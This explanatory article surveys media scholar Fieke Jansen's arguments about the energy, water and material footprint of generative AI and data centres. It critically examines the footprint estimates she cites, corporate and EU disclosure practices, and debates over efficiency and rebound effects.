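# Fieke Jansen on the energy and water footprint of generative AI

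## Who Fieke Jansen is and what she argues

Fieke Jansen is an assistant professor of media studies at the University of Amsterdam who studies the environmental costs of computing. Her central claim is that the total growth of computing is a bigger problem than the waste in any one machine, and that public authorities should decide what computing is for. The industry mostly treats the environmental costs of data centres, the buildings full of servers that store data and run computation, as an engineering matter, to be handled by making machines more efficient, buying renewable power and reporting the results. Jansen does not oppose these measures. In *What are we sustaining, the internet or the planet?* (2025), a post for the Public Interest Technology Group, she accepts that engineering will help cut the internet's emissions, but asks "how much internet do we actually need and at what cost?"

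Generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, has made the question more important. In *More compute for a burning planet*, a talk at the University of Copenhagen, Jansen calls data centres the Achilles heel of the AI industry. She argues that their expansion for AI is causing conflicts worldwide over land, water, energy and raw materials, and that whoever can pay most gets served first.

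Jansen came to the subject from digital rights, the field concerned with privacy, surveillance and freedom online. She set up the Digital Defenders Partnership at Hivos, a Dutch development organisation, and led a programme called Politics of Data at the non-profit Tactical Tech, according to a conference biography from PublicSpaces. Her PhD at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab was on data-driven policing, particularly risk scoring and biometric recognition. She then held fellowships at Mozilla, where she became interested in AI and the environment, and at the Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for an internet free of fossil fuels. She writes in *Framing the climate crisis as a core digital rights issue* that she started the Green Web Foundation fellowship wanting to cover every environmental harm of the internet, but ended up focusing on persuading funders of digital rights groups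 that climate was their concern too.

Jansen then founded the critical infrastructure lab in Amsterdam with Maxigas Dunajcsik and Niels ten Oever. The lab works on the environment, geopolitics and technical standards. She also co-led the Green Screen Coalition, which brings climate justice and digital rights groups together, and later became its strategic advisor. So she writes openly as an advocate as well as a scholar, and her fellowship profile lists "tech skeptic" before "researcher".

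### What a request to a generative model uses

Answering a question typed into a chatbot is the last step of a long industrial process that begins in mines and chip factories. The factories slice purified silicon into wafers and build circuits on them layer by layer, in hundreds of steps that use electricity, very pure rinsing water and hazardous chemicals. Jansen emphasises this stage in *Sustainable and Equitable Infrastructures* (2025) because it involves toxic and carcinogenic substances, so a silicon chip has already caused heavy pollution before anyone switches it on. Other firms assemble the chips into servers, ship them to data centres and, some years later, scrap them. The embodied impact of hardware is the energy, water, materials and pollution involved in making, moving and disposing of it.

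The chips in a data centre do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds a model from data. For a large model, thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The user's text travels over the network to a data centre, where software splits it into small units called tokens, and the model produces its reply one token at a time. Each new token takes another round of calculation, so a long answer uses more electricity than a short one from the same model.

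Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which fans or liquid carry away from the chips. In many data centres, the heat then passes into water that runs through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs roughly 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a tower that relied on evaporation alone would lose about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Water consumption is the water that evaporates or is otherwise not returned to its source. Water withdrawal is larger because it counts all the water taken, including what the operator later returns.

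An operator can avoid most of the water loss with sealed loops and refrigeration, but refrigeration usually takes more electricity. Generating that electricity can move the water use elsewhere, because coal, gas and nuclear plants mostly cool by evaporating water. Accounts of AI's water use therefore separate on-site water, which cools the data centre, from off-site water, which the power plants supplying it use.

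Put together, the footprint of one request has roughly this form:

*inference for that request + (training ÷ all requests the model ever answers) + (embodied impact ÷ all requests the hardware ever serves)*

The two divisions are directly relevant to Jansen's argument. As more people use a model, the footprint of its training and hardware is spread over more requests, so the average per request falls. The total still rises, and rivers, mines and power grids have to supply that total. A company can truthfully report a shrinking footprint per request in a year when it uses more water and power than ever.

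Jansen compares that total with planetary boundaries, a scientific framework that estimates safe limits on human activity for nine Earth-system processes, including climate change, biodiversity loss and nutrient cycles. In the post for the Public Interest Technology Group, she writes that humanity has already exceeded several of these limits. They apply to the planet as a whole and aren't divided among industries such as computing, steel and farming, so someone has to decide how to share whatever room is left. In the slides for her keynote *Governing infrastructures* (2025), Jansen describes planning under such limits as a matter of "choice and prioritisation", and she wants that choice to be under public control.

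### How the argument grew

In early 2022, people in the Netherlands were arguing over two planned data centres, one for Microsoft and one for Meta. Jansen wrote about the dispute in *The politics of data centers*, a post she wrote alone for the Green Web Foundation. According to press reports at the time, Meta's site would use twice as much energy as Amsterdam, and Microsoft's would take the entire output of a large wind farm. Residents of the polders, the reclaimed land where the turbines stood, already lived with the noise, the lights and the altered horizon. They had expected the turbines to supply green power to hundreds of thousands of households. The state had heavily subsidised such wind farms but, as Jansen explains, let the owners sell the power to anyone.

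Jansen proposes what she calls a justice lens, which in practice means starting with the people most affected and asking who bears the harm, who benefits and who decides. Carbon accounts don't answer these questions. A data centre that runs on wind looks nearly clean in a carbon account. A wider account, covering the whole grid, might include the effect of households now having to draw their power from somewhere else, but only as a quantity of carbon. Jansen takes the lens from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that justice is itself political and that there is no single ideal theory of it, only competing ones.

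In the Dutch case, residents bore the harm, and the wind farm owners and two American companies benefited. Jansen took longest to answer the question of who decided. Formally, the municipalities did, because the national government had been delegating planning decisions to them. But the Netherlands Foreign Investment Agency, part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, had helped Facebook find a location, introduced it to the right officials and used its influence to get the site priority for a grid connection. By the time the public heard of the plans, it was mostly too late to influence them. On 16 February 2022, the government imposed a nine-month ban on new data centres but exempted Meta's. Jansen thought the ban might help some residents but did not fix the flaws in the decision-making.

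The same questions made her distrust the climate pledges that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Apple had published in 2019. The pledges covered carbon, rare metals and water but left out issues that some employees at these companies had complained about, such as donations to politicians who deny climate change, climate disinformation on social media and the industry's part in expanding oil and gas extraction. Jansen wanted to know "whose and which harms" the companies were trying to reduce.

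Her evidence of objections to the sites came from local newspaper clippings, blogs and statements from groups that had organised against data centres. These sources are good evidence of what opponents objected to, but much weaker evidence of what residents in general thought. A justice lens also can't establish how large a harm is, which still requires measurements. It has no rule for choosing between affected groups who want different things, which is perhaps to be expected of an approach built on Young.

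The post does not mention AI. ChatGPT came out some nine months later.

In *The Climate Crisis is a Digital Rights Crisis*, Jansen, Gülmez and colleagues (2023) put the question to the digital rights movement, reporting on a workshop they had held with civil society representatives and policymakers at a digital rights event in Brussels. The Dutch post had looked at people living next to the infrastructure, and the paper adds the communities whose land and labour are used to produce it and who often remain poorly connected themselves. It also covers harms from the technology's use, including disinformation and the surveillance of climate activists and land defenders.

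The participants were mainly concerned with the material side of digital infrastructure. They knew governance and business models mattered but gave them less attention. This finding is slightly awkward for Jansen, because she puts governance at the centre and the participants were her natural allies. It comes from one workshop, so it indicates little more than how some campaigners framed the problem in 2023.

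*The problem is growth* (2023), Jansen's chapter in Corinne Cath's collection *Eaten by the Internet*, examines the business model more fully. It opens with lithium mines in the Andes and dumps of electronic waste in Ghana. These places seem remote from a spotless data centre, but it could not run without them. Jansen then sorts the usual responses into two groups. In the first, companies try to shrink the internet's own impact through efficiency, renewable energy and carbon offsets. In the second, companies and governments present computing as a way to make transport, farming and other industries cleaner. She objects that both leave economic growth out of the discussion.

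Jansen explains the industry's continued growth with Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb about the value of networks. Among *n* users there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the value of the network grows roughly with *n*², while its cost grows in proportion to *n* if each new user costs the same to connect. (Jansen writes that the value grows exponentially, but the usual form of the law uses the square, which is enough for her argument.) Beyond a certain size, each new user adds more value than cost, and the gap widens with each one, so on this reasoning a company never reaches a size at which it would want to stop growing. The law suits a social network better than a chatbot, whose users gain little directly from one another's presence. She therefore needs another explanation for AI's growth, and in the Copenhagen talk she points to European policy, which in her view equates economic growth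 with an endless expansion of data centres.

Jansen's argument depends on her claim that there is "little evidence" that business growth can be separated from environmental damage. This is the chapter's most contestable claim, and she leaves most of the proof to other writers. Britain and Germany have both cut their carbon emissions over decades in which their economies grew, so some separation is possible for carbon at the level of a country. Their record doesn't show whether it can go far or fast enough, or whether it is possible for minerals, land or water, which Jansen also counts. Her remedies in the chapter are still tentative. She names reduction, limits and redistribution as values to explore, and offers small experiments as examples, such as Solar Protocol, a network of solar-powered servers that delivers a web page from wherever the sun is shining.

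The chapter is about the internet as a whole. It mentions AI only in passing, mostly in a list of things whose footprint researchers had measured, alongside internet searches and running data centres.

*From growth to scarcity* (2025), also by Jansen alone, moves from the companies to the organisations that govern the internet. In the subtitle, she asks whether internet governance can meet the ecological crisis. The chapter came out in June 2025 in *Critical Internet Governance*, a collection that grew out of a workshop the lab had co-organised the year before. According to the lab's summary, published by the Internet Society Foundation (2025), Jansen draws on political ecology, the study of how power and economic interest shape the use of nature, and treats the ecological crisis as the context that any modernisation of infrastructure has to take into account. The idea of scarcity in the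 title is also central to her later work. In 2023 she was asking for limits in general terms. By 2025 she was proposing scarcity as the starting point for planning, and she and her colleagues had begun trying the idea out in workshops.

By then AI appeared in her titles, and she co-wrote more of her work. The University of Amsterdam's list of her publications includes *Predatory Delay and Other Myths of 'Sustainable AI'* (2024), written with Michelle Thorne, and *More Compute for a Burning Planet?* (2026), written with ten Oever. In an earlier version of the second paper, part of the conference panel *Infrastructural Ruptures* (2025), Jansen and ten Oever remark that concern about the technology industry's ecological impact predates generative AI. Jansen's own writing on the subject does too. They present AI as worsening an existing problem, through the harm done in running the machines and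 the harm embodied in them.

Some of the texts were issued by coalitions, including *Within Bounds*, a statement on limiting AI's environmental impact from the Green Screen Coalition and other civil society groups. Such statements record what the signatories could agree on, which may be milder or sharper than what Jansen would write alone. Her lab also sent a joint letter with Leitmotiv, Advocates for the Future, Bits of Freedom and DeGoedeZaak about a plan for three data centre towers in Amsterdam. Jansen described the letter in an interview for the University of Amsterdam's *From geopolitics to geobacter* (2026), where she said the towers could use as much electricity as all the city's households combined. The coalition also took legal advice on whether the permit procedure was lawful, and has been passing the findings to members of the municipal council and the provincial executive.

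## Estimates of the footprint and what companies disclose

Jansen takes her footprint figures from engineers, agencies and journalists rather than measuring them herself. Most of them appear in *Predatory Delay and Other Myths of 'Sustainable AI'*, her 2024 chapter with Thorne for the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group. Jansen and Thorne mainly argue there that hopes for future technology postpone climate action, and they use the figures to show that AI consumes physical resources. Some of the figures remain more accurate than others.

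### Water for one model and one answer

Jansen and Thorne write that training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, "directly evaporated 700,000 liters of clean freshwater". They took the figure from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* by Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), who estimated it from electricity use. Li and colleagues multiplied the estimated electricity used in training, 1,287 megawatt-hours, by 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average for Microsoft's American data centres. The site where GPT-3 was trained isn't public. The result would be 2.1 million litres at the rate for Microsoft's Arizona site and 180,000 litres at the Virginia rate. Li and colleagues therefore wrote that training "can" evaporate 700,000 litres, but Jansen and Thorne state that it did.

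The figure also leaves out most of the water, because it covers only what evaporates on-site. The journal version of the study (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds 4.7 million litres of off-site water, for a total of 5.4 million. Jansen and Thorne therefore presented the number as more certain than it was, though if anything it was too low.

Their other water figure, from the same study, is about 500 ml for every 10 to 50 responses, and it does include off-site water. The range mostly reflects location. Half a litre covers about 10 responses at Microsoft's site in Washington state and about 70 in Ireland, and the American average is 16.9 ml per response. Water use per response is high in Washington partly because it relies on hydropower, and the count includes extra evaporation caused by the dams.

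Two years after that first estimate, Google published a far lower one in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Using readings from its own machines, the company found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 ml of water. The older range works out at 10 to 50 ml per response, which is 38 to 192 times as much water. The older American average is 65 times as much.

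Most of this gap has an explanation. Both teams used some version of the following sum, in which "overhead" is the building's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses:

*water per response = server electricity × (on-site litres per kWh + overhead × off-site litres per kWh)*

Li and colleagues estimated that a GPT-3 request uses 16.9 ml of water. They multiplied 4 watt-hours of electricity by the water used per kilowatt-hour, which was 0.55 litres on site plus 3.14 litres off site, with the off-site figure multiplied by 1.17 to account for data-centre overhead. Google's engineers counted only on-site water, which is 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour at their data centres. Including off-site water at the same American average adds 0.75 ml to the estimate for a Gemini prompt, bringing it to about 1 ml and reducing the gap between the two estimates from 65-fold to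 about 17-fold.

Nearly all of the remaining gap is in electricity use, which Li and colleagues put at 4 watt-hours per GPT-3 request and Google puts at 0.24 for its median prompt. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, whereas Google's newer models use only a small share of their parameters at a time and run on chips that handle many prompts at once. Elsworth and colleagues also report that the median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. That implies about 8 watt-hours a year earlier, twice the GPT-3 figure, so the date of measurement alone could explain the difference in electricity use. The requests may also differ in length. Li and colleagues assumed up to 800 words of input and 150 to 300 of output, but Google gives no length for its median prompt.

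Google's engineers describe their result as "orders of magnitude less" than earlier estimates, but they compare it with figures that include off-site water, which theirs excludes. According to VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025), Google says it excludes this water because it does not fully control how power plants use water. This is a weak reason, because Google doesn't control the plants' carbon emissions either, and it counts those.

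Mistral AI, a French developer, used a much wider boundary that included a share of the impact of making the servers. In *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), the company estimated the footprint of a 400-token response at 45 ml of water and 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Source | Request | Electricity | Water | Water counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3, medium length, US average | 4 Wh | 16.9 ml | On-site and off-site |
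| Elsworth and colleagues | Gemini, median text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml | On-site |
| Mistral AI | Le Chat, 400-token response | Not given | 45 ml | On-site, off-site and hardware manufacture |

The half-litre figure is thus a fair estimate for GPT-3, but it is probably much too high for a short question to Gemini today and could be far too low for other uses. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that making a video, or setting an AI agent to work on a long task, can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer. Google's median doesn't reflect the size of such heavy requests, so multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give a reliable total. Le Goff (2025), in *Not greenwashing, but still…*, cites Google's own report, which shows that the company's total water consumption rose 28 percent in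 2024, to about 30 billion litres.

### Electricity forecasts that ran ahead

Jansen and Thorne cite a 2024 IEA forecast that data centres in the European Union would use almost 150 terawatt-hours (TWh) by 2026. That forecast now looks much too high. According to later IEA data cited in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), the whole of Europe had about 15 percent of the world's data centre demand in 2024, or 60 to 70 TWh. Demand would have had to more than double in two years to reach the forecast, but worldwide it grew by 17 percent in 2025. The IEA may have changed what it counts, which would explain part of the difference.

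The Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, which Jansen's lab helped to issue, said that data centres worldwide could use over 1,000 TWh by 2026. That figure was near the top of the IEA's range at the time, which included cryptocurrency mining. The IEA now puts the total at 485 TWh for 2025. If demand grows as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025, the total for 2026 will be around 570 TWh. The IEA expects 950 TWh in 2030, so the statement was right that demand would grow but about four years too early.

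Jansen and Thorne's estimate that data centres use a fifth of Ireland's electricity has held up. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) gives about 20 percent of the country's metered supply, again from the IEA, and 25 percent for Virginia. For Jansen's purposes, these local figures matter more than the world total, which would still be only about 3 percent in 2030, because data centres cluster in places where they already compete with other users for the grid.

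### Did companies underreport by 660 percent?

The weakest number in the chapter is the claim that large AI providers "underreport data center emissions by 660 percent". Jansen and Thorne cite a September 2024 *Guardian* article whose headline was that emissions are "probably 662% higher" than the companies claim. Underreporting by 660 percent would mean reporting negative emissions. If a company claims 100 tonnes and the real figure is 662 percent higher, the real figure is 762 tonnes, and the company has underreported its emissions by 87 percent.

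The gap comes mostly from two accepted ways of counting emissions, although "underreport" also suggests concealment. A data centre draws its power from the local grid, which may run on coal and gas. Its owner can separately buy green-power certificates or sign a contract with a wind farm elsewhere. Location-based accounting ignores these purchases and uses the average emissions of the local grid, while market-based accounting deducts them. For Google in 2024, the location-based figure is 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour and the market-based figure is 94. Google's figure of 0.03 grams per Gemini prompt is market-based, and the location-based equivalent would be about 0.09.

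Le Goff compares location-based and market-based emissions from purchased energy, which is almost all electricity. Microsoft's location-based emissions in 2024 were 9.96 million tonnes, 38 times its market-based figure of 0.26 million. Google's were 11.3 million against 3.1 million, a little under four times. A single percentage for the whole industry would obscure this difference between the companies. The gap between the two methods is much smaller when the total includes other emissions, such as those of suppliers. Microsoft's location-based total would then be about 25.2 million tonnes, instead of the 15.5 million it reports. Le Goff took both sets of figures from the companies' own reports and finds no rule-breaking, but he objects that the companies base their publicity on the lower, market-based figures.

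Jansen and Thorne identify a real problem but describe it badly. Renewable energy certificates can encourage investment in wind and solar power, but buying one does not immediately change what the local power station burns.

### The footprint of AI as a whole

No company separates AI from its other computing in its environmental reports, so any worldwide total has to be calculated from other estimates. De Vries-Gao, a data scientist at VU Amsterdam, starts from estimates that AI hardware could draw 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and up to 23 gigawatts at the end of 2025, equivalent to 82 and 201 TWh over a full year. He multiplies both by 396 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the average for data centres implied by IEA data, and gets 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes for 2025. For comparison, New York City emitted 52.2 million tonnes in 2023.

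The low end assumes that AI did not grow during 2025, and the high end assumes that all the machines installed by December had been running since January. The true figure should lie between them if his inputs are right. The IEA put AI at 15 percent of data centre demand in 2024, and the consumption of AI-focused data centres then grew by half, which suggests about 100 TWh for 2025, in the lower half of the range. The range also leaves out the uncertainty about where the machines are. The grids that serve the American data centres of Apple, Google and Meta emit between 170 and 460 grams per kilowatt-hour.

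De Vries-Gao's water estimate, 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres, is less certain. It assumes about 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, most of it used off-site. The IEA estimated only 560 billion litres for all data centres in 2023, but de Vries-Gao thinks it underestimated off-site water use by a factor of three to four. Of the 11 companies he examined, only Meta reports off-site water use. For 2024 it reported 72 billion litres off-site and 3 billion on-site. If other companies resemble Meta, their published totals omit nearly all the water they use, though a single company is weak evidence for the whole industry.

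### Mines, chip factories and scrap

De Vries-Gao leaves out hardware manufacturing, as do Li and colleagues in their GPT-3 estimate, for lack of public data. Jansen and Thorne give this stage more weight than any of these measurements do. They argue that new AI chips do more work per unit of energy but use more resources in total, and that replacing old equipment creates waste that harms people living nearby. Their evidence includes studies of births in Guiyu in China, DNA damage among teenage scavengers in Lagos, and childhood lymphoma near burn sites in the West Bank. These studies concern electronic waste in general, so they show the harm careless disposal can do but not how much of the waste comes from AI.

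AI's share is hard to measure at both the start and the end of a machine's life. A data centre's electricity is metered, but the materials in its servers have passed through mines, smelters and chip factories in many countries, and each firm knows only its own part. Tubaro notes that more than three-quarters of the world's electronic waste goes undocumented, and that the few studies of its treatment use methods that can't be compared. She also cites a life-cycle study of one generative AI service, which found that running it for a year required as much minerals and metals as making 5,659 smartphones. Almost all of that came from users' own devices and ordinary web servers, which most accounts of AI leave out.

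Mistral AI tried to count materials, and estimates that a 400-token response uses 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent. This unit weights each material by how fast people are using up its reserves, so a kilogram of gold counts for millions of times more than a kilogram of copper. It measures only depletion, not harms such as water pollution or damage to miners' lungs. Mistral acknowledges that it had to approximate the impact of AI chips because no reliable inventory of their materials exists. Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked on the study, likewise calls the hardware's share significant but difficult to measure.

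Even the hardware's share of carbon emissions depends on how electricity emissions are counted. In Google's market-based figures, emissions from sources other than electricity, chiefly making the machines, are about 30 percent of the total for a Gemini prompt. With location-based figures, their share falls to about 11 percent because the electricity emissions are higher and the others are unchanged.

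### What campaigners ask for and what Europe collects

*Within Bounds* calls for disclosure that would fill most of these gaps. Its signatories want figures for the whole AI life cycle, from the supply chain through training to inference, including emissions that AI makes possible elsewhere, for example by helping to find oil. They want each data centre's water use, electricity use and actual mix of fossil fuels. They also want builders to disclose a site's location, expected energy demand and local effects before construction, while the public can still object. Operators would report how much hardware they have, the energy and water used and pollution caused in making it, how long it lasts and where it ends up. The signatories say that transparency is no "silver bullet", and Jansen shares that doubt.

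Voluntary reporting falls well short of this. De Vries-Gao's review found that Apple and Meta reported electricity use for individual data centres, and Google reported water use. Amazon did not disclose even its company-wide electricity use, and ByteDance and CoreWeave published no environmental reports.

European law requires operators to report more. Under the 2023 revision of the Energy Efficiency Directive, they must report energy and water use, among other things, for each data centre. The reports cover only sites already in operation and leave out the embodied impact of the servers, so they do not meet two of the campaigners' demands. Two of the main indicators are also ratios. One is power usage effectiveness, the "overhead" in the water sum above, and the other is litres of water per unit of computing energy. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026), in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative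 AI*, warn that a site can improve such scores as it expands. Suppose a site with 10 megawatts of computing and an overhead of 1.36, roughly the European average, grows to 100 megawatts with an overhead of 1.21. Its score improves even though it draws about nine times as much power.

The public cannot see the figures for single sites. In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, an investigation for the journalists' group Investigate Europe, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had secured a clause that keeps these figures confidential. The European Commission's first draft, from December 2023, already provided for publication only "in aggregated form", according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big Tech lobbied the EU to hide data centers' environmental toll*, so it never promised a public list of sites. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*,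 the Commission copied the lobbyists' amendment, and the aim was to stop campaigners from obtaining the data. AlgorithmWatch signed *Within Bounds* and is not neutral, so the matching text is stronger evidence than its claim about the motive. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause "unlawful" and asked the Commission to scrap it, as Joyner and Schmidt (2026) reported. Jahangir (2026) writes in *Why the EU's data center boom is a black box* that many operators have not filed reports at all.

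In the Netherlands, some of the data did not reach the government either. On 1 January 2026, the newspaper *NRC* reported that Google and Microsoft were keeping the energy use of their very large (hyperscale) data centres secret from the state. Jimmy Dijk, a Socialist member of parliament, asked for an explanation. Climate minister Van Veldhoven-van der Meer replied in April that the companies had supplied what officials asked for (Dijk and Van Veldhoven-van der Meer, 2026). The government's forms had told operators they could leave out confidential business data. European rules from 2024 required operators to submit all the data and protected confidential data only from publication, but the ministry at first put off changing the forms. For 2026 it is asking for all the data. Grid operators know how much energy each data centre uses, but the minister said they may share this only with the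 regulators who enforce energy-saving rules.

Companies say they withhold the data because it is commercially sensitive. The concern has some merit, since a site's electricity use gives a competitor a rough idea of how many chips are running there and how fast the owner is expanding. But Apple and Meta publish the electricity use of their own sites, apparently without serious harm. The argument is weaker still for water use, which reveals less about the computing and matters more to the neighbours.

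Poor data can exaggerate the footprint as well as hide it. According to Adshead's *Data dive* (2026), a government-linked body in Britain forecast a massive water shortfall that its own dataset did not support. Confusing withdrawal with consumption can also easily inflate an estimate. Li and colleagues projected that AI would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 but evaporate only about an eleventh of that, and they compared the larger figure with Denmark's withdrawals. *Expert Assessment* (2025) changes the comparison to Denmark's "yearly consumption". Companies' figures can make the footprint look smaller. Microsoft's reported water consumption fell from almost 8 billion litres in 2023 to almost 6 billion in 2024, a drop Le Goff attributes to a new estimation method.

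## Her analysis of industry texts and the limits of efficiency

Jansen has also studied how the engineers who design the internet describe its environmental harm. In December 2022, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) held an online workshop on the subject. The IAB advises the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical standards that networks use to exchange data. Jansen submitted a paper with Maya Richman and later analysed the other 26. *Report from the IAB Workshop on Environmental Impact of Internet Applications* (Arkko, Perkins and Krishnan, 2024) puts the number of accepted papers at 26 but lists 27, including hers, so she appears to have analysed all the others.

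In her keynote slides, Jansen calls her method inductive thematic analysis, meaning that she drew her themes from the papers instead of starting with a fixed list. She wanted to know how the papers framed problems and solutions, and what they left out. These questions come from the work of the policy scholar Carol Bacchi, who argues that a description of a problem already favours certain solutions. For example, if the problem is described as not knowing how much power a router uses, the obvious solution is to measure it.

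Jansen found that the papers mostly assumed that digitisation is crucial to economic and social progress. They acknowledged that the internet adds to carbon emissions and that making hardware does damage, but also predicted that computing would cut emissions in transport, farming and other industries. They stressed the lack of accurate, detailed data on energy use and carbon.

The engineers therefore proposed standard ways to measure the footprint and greater use of renewable energy. They also suggested "carbon-aware" routing, which sends traffic through places where the electricity is cleaner. Tasks that can wait would run when wind or solar power is plentiful, and idle equipment would go into a sleep mode. Sleep mode matters because, as Arkko and colleagues report, power use in many parts of the network does not fall in proportion to traffic, so steering data away from a device saves little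 energy unless the device can slow down or sleep. Energy use also jumps when operators add capacity for a new peak in traffic, even if average demand has barely changed.

Jansen notes that the papers leave out the question of how much internet people need. In her post for the Public Interest Technology Group, she traces the omission to a belief that internet governance should not limit the network's growth.

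Some of the workshop papers did discuss limits. In *Frugal Computing*, Vanderbauwhede (2023) argues that society should treat computing resources as "finite and precious" and use them only when necessary. Vesna Manojlovic, who wrote another of the papers, recounts in RIPE Labs' *A plea for climate justice* that she called for computing to use 10 percent less energy and materials each year. Arkko and colleagues mention "sufficiency" as a useful aim and suggest avoiding cryptocurrencies, which is a judgement about what computing is for. Jansen's finding is therefore better read as one about emphasis. Neither her slides nor her post gives the number of papers that discussed limits.

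The organisers had also ruled that the workshop would not decide what public policy should be, or discuss it at length. That agenda may partly explain the silence about growth. Jansen could fairly answer that the agenda is part of the framing she was studying.

### Scalar mismatch

Jansen argues that these remedies work at a different scale from the problem they are meant to solve. She calls this a scalar mismatch, a term she takes from the pollution scholar Max Liboiron. Better routing may lower the carbon emitted per gigabyte, but Jansen is concerned with the network's total demand for energy, land and minerals. In the abstract of her preprint *A scalar mismatch*, she goes further and argues that sustainability has become a "justification regime" for the internet's growth. The workshop papers can show that engineers wanted growth and efficiency together, but not that work on efficiency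 caused any expansion.

The engineers have since broadened their view. York (2026), in *Climate and Environmental Sustainability Within the IETF and IRTF*, describes a community that now thinks technical standards can make a difference to sustainability. Slides from the IETF's 126th meeting present a research group's draft that covers land, ecosystems and water as well as carbon. This answers part of Jansen's criticism, but the draft lists things to consider and does not set a limit on growth.

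Document analysis is good evidence of how a group presents a problem, but it can't establish how much energy a network uses or how much a sleep mode would save. Applying Jansen's findings to AI also requires a further inference, because the papers were due before ChatGPT came out and are about the internet, whose engineers have little say over how many chips a company buys. In AI, most of the energy goes into calculation, and the companies that sell it decide how much to build.

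### Can efficiency keep computing within limits?

Jansen's argument about efficiency applies to AI more directly because it concerns costs and demand, whatever the technology. In her PITG post it runs roughly as follows:

1. Greater efficiency lowers the cost of each task.
2. Companies and users reinvest the savings in more tasks or larger ones.
3. Total resource use therefore grows.
4. So efficiency alone cannot keep computing within planetary limits.

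The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that extra use cancels out. In the extreme case, known as Jevons' paradox or backfire, total use rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when he rejected the idea that using coal more economically would reduce consumption. "The very contrary is the truth," he wrote, in a passage that *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes.

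The arithmetic is simple:

*total energy = energy per task × number of tasks*

If the energy per task falls by half and the number of tasks triples, total energy use rises by 50 percent (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). More generally, if each task needs 1/*k* as much energy, the total falls only when the number of tasks grows by less than a factor of *k*.

This calculation does not account for why the number of tasks grew. If it would have tripled anyway, total energy use would also have tripled without the improvement, so efficiency has halved the final figure. If it tripled only because tasks became cheaper, the improvement has raised energy use by half. Either way, efficiency is not enough to stop total energy use from rising, but it adds to the rise only if the lower cost itself more than doubles the number of tasks.

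In one post, Jansen writes that engineering solutions will help but have limited effect while growth goes unquestioned. She adds in it that efficiency gains have historically increased the total consumption of natural resources, and that relying on them can lead to "more harm than good".

Economists disagree about how often the stronger claim is true. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) describes theoretical work that makes backfire at least a reasonable hypothesis, but also cites authors who deny it. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation of a 5 percent efficiency improvement across all sectors. Extra use cancelled 30 percent of the saving in the short run and 50 percent in the long run, so energy use still fell by 3.5 percent in the short run and 2.5 percent in the long run.

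Whether more efficient computing reduces total energy use depends largely on how strongly demand responds to price. Economists call this elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price falls in line with the energy per task, total energy use rises when the elasticity is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for rented cloud computers. One study found 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013, but two more recent studies found lower averages, between 0.63 and 0.94 in one and about 0.5 in the other. Halving the price and energy of a task would raise total energy use by about 15 percent at an elasticity of 1.2 and cut it by about 29 percent at 0.5.

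The newer estimates are evidence against the stronger claim, but none is specific to AI, and data on existing customers may miss uses that nobody has invented yet. Energy is also only part of the price, since customers pay for chips and buildings too. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) does report an elasticity above 1 after AI prices halve, but that result comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions about demand.

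The record of data centres before the AI boom also supports Jansen's argument less than the history of coal does. The IEA estimates that between 2015 and 2022 their workload grew by 340 percent and their energy use by 20 to 70 percent, so the energy needed for a given amount of work fell by roughly 60 to 70 percent. Even then, efficiency didn't fully offset the growth in workload, but without it the same growth would have more than quadrupled energy use. Some of that growth surely depended on computing becoming cheaper, so these figures don't show whether efficiency did more good than harm.

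AI may not follow that pattern. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) contrasts earlier computing, where demand was finite and efficiency could keep total energy use roughly constant, with models that reason at length before they answer. These models can use almost any amount of extra computing to attempt harder problems or think for longer, so demand has no obvious limit. This is a plausible argument about future demand, though not a measurement of it.

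Recent figures fit the weaker claim well. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by Google's median text prompt fell 33-fold in a year, yet according to IEA data, the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by half in 2025. Ordinary text prompts can't explain that growth unless their number also rose about 33-fold. Training, video and long agent tasks are likelier causes, and low-energy text prompts may have done little to bring them about.

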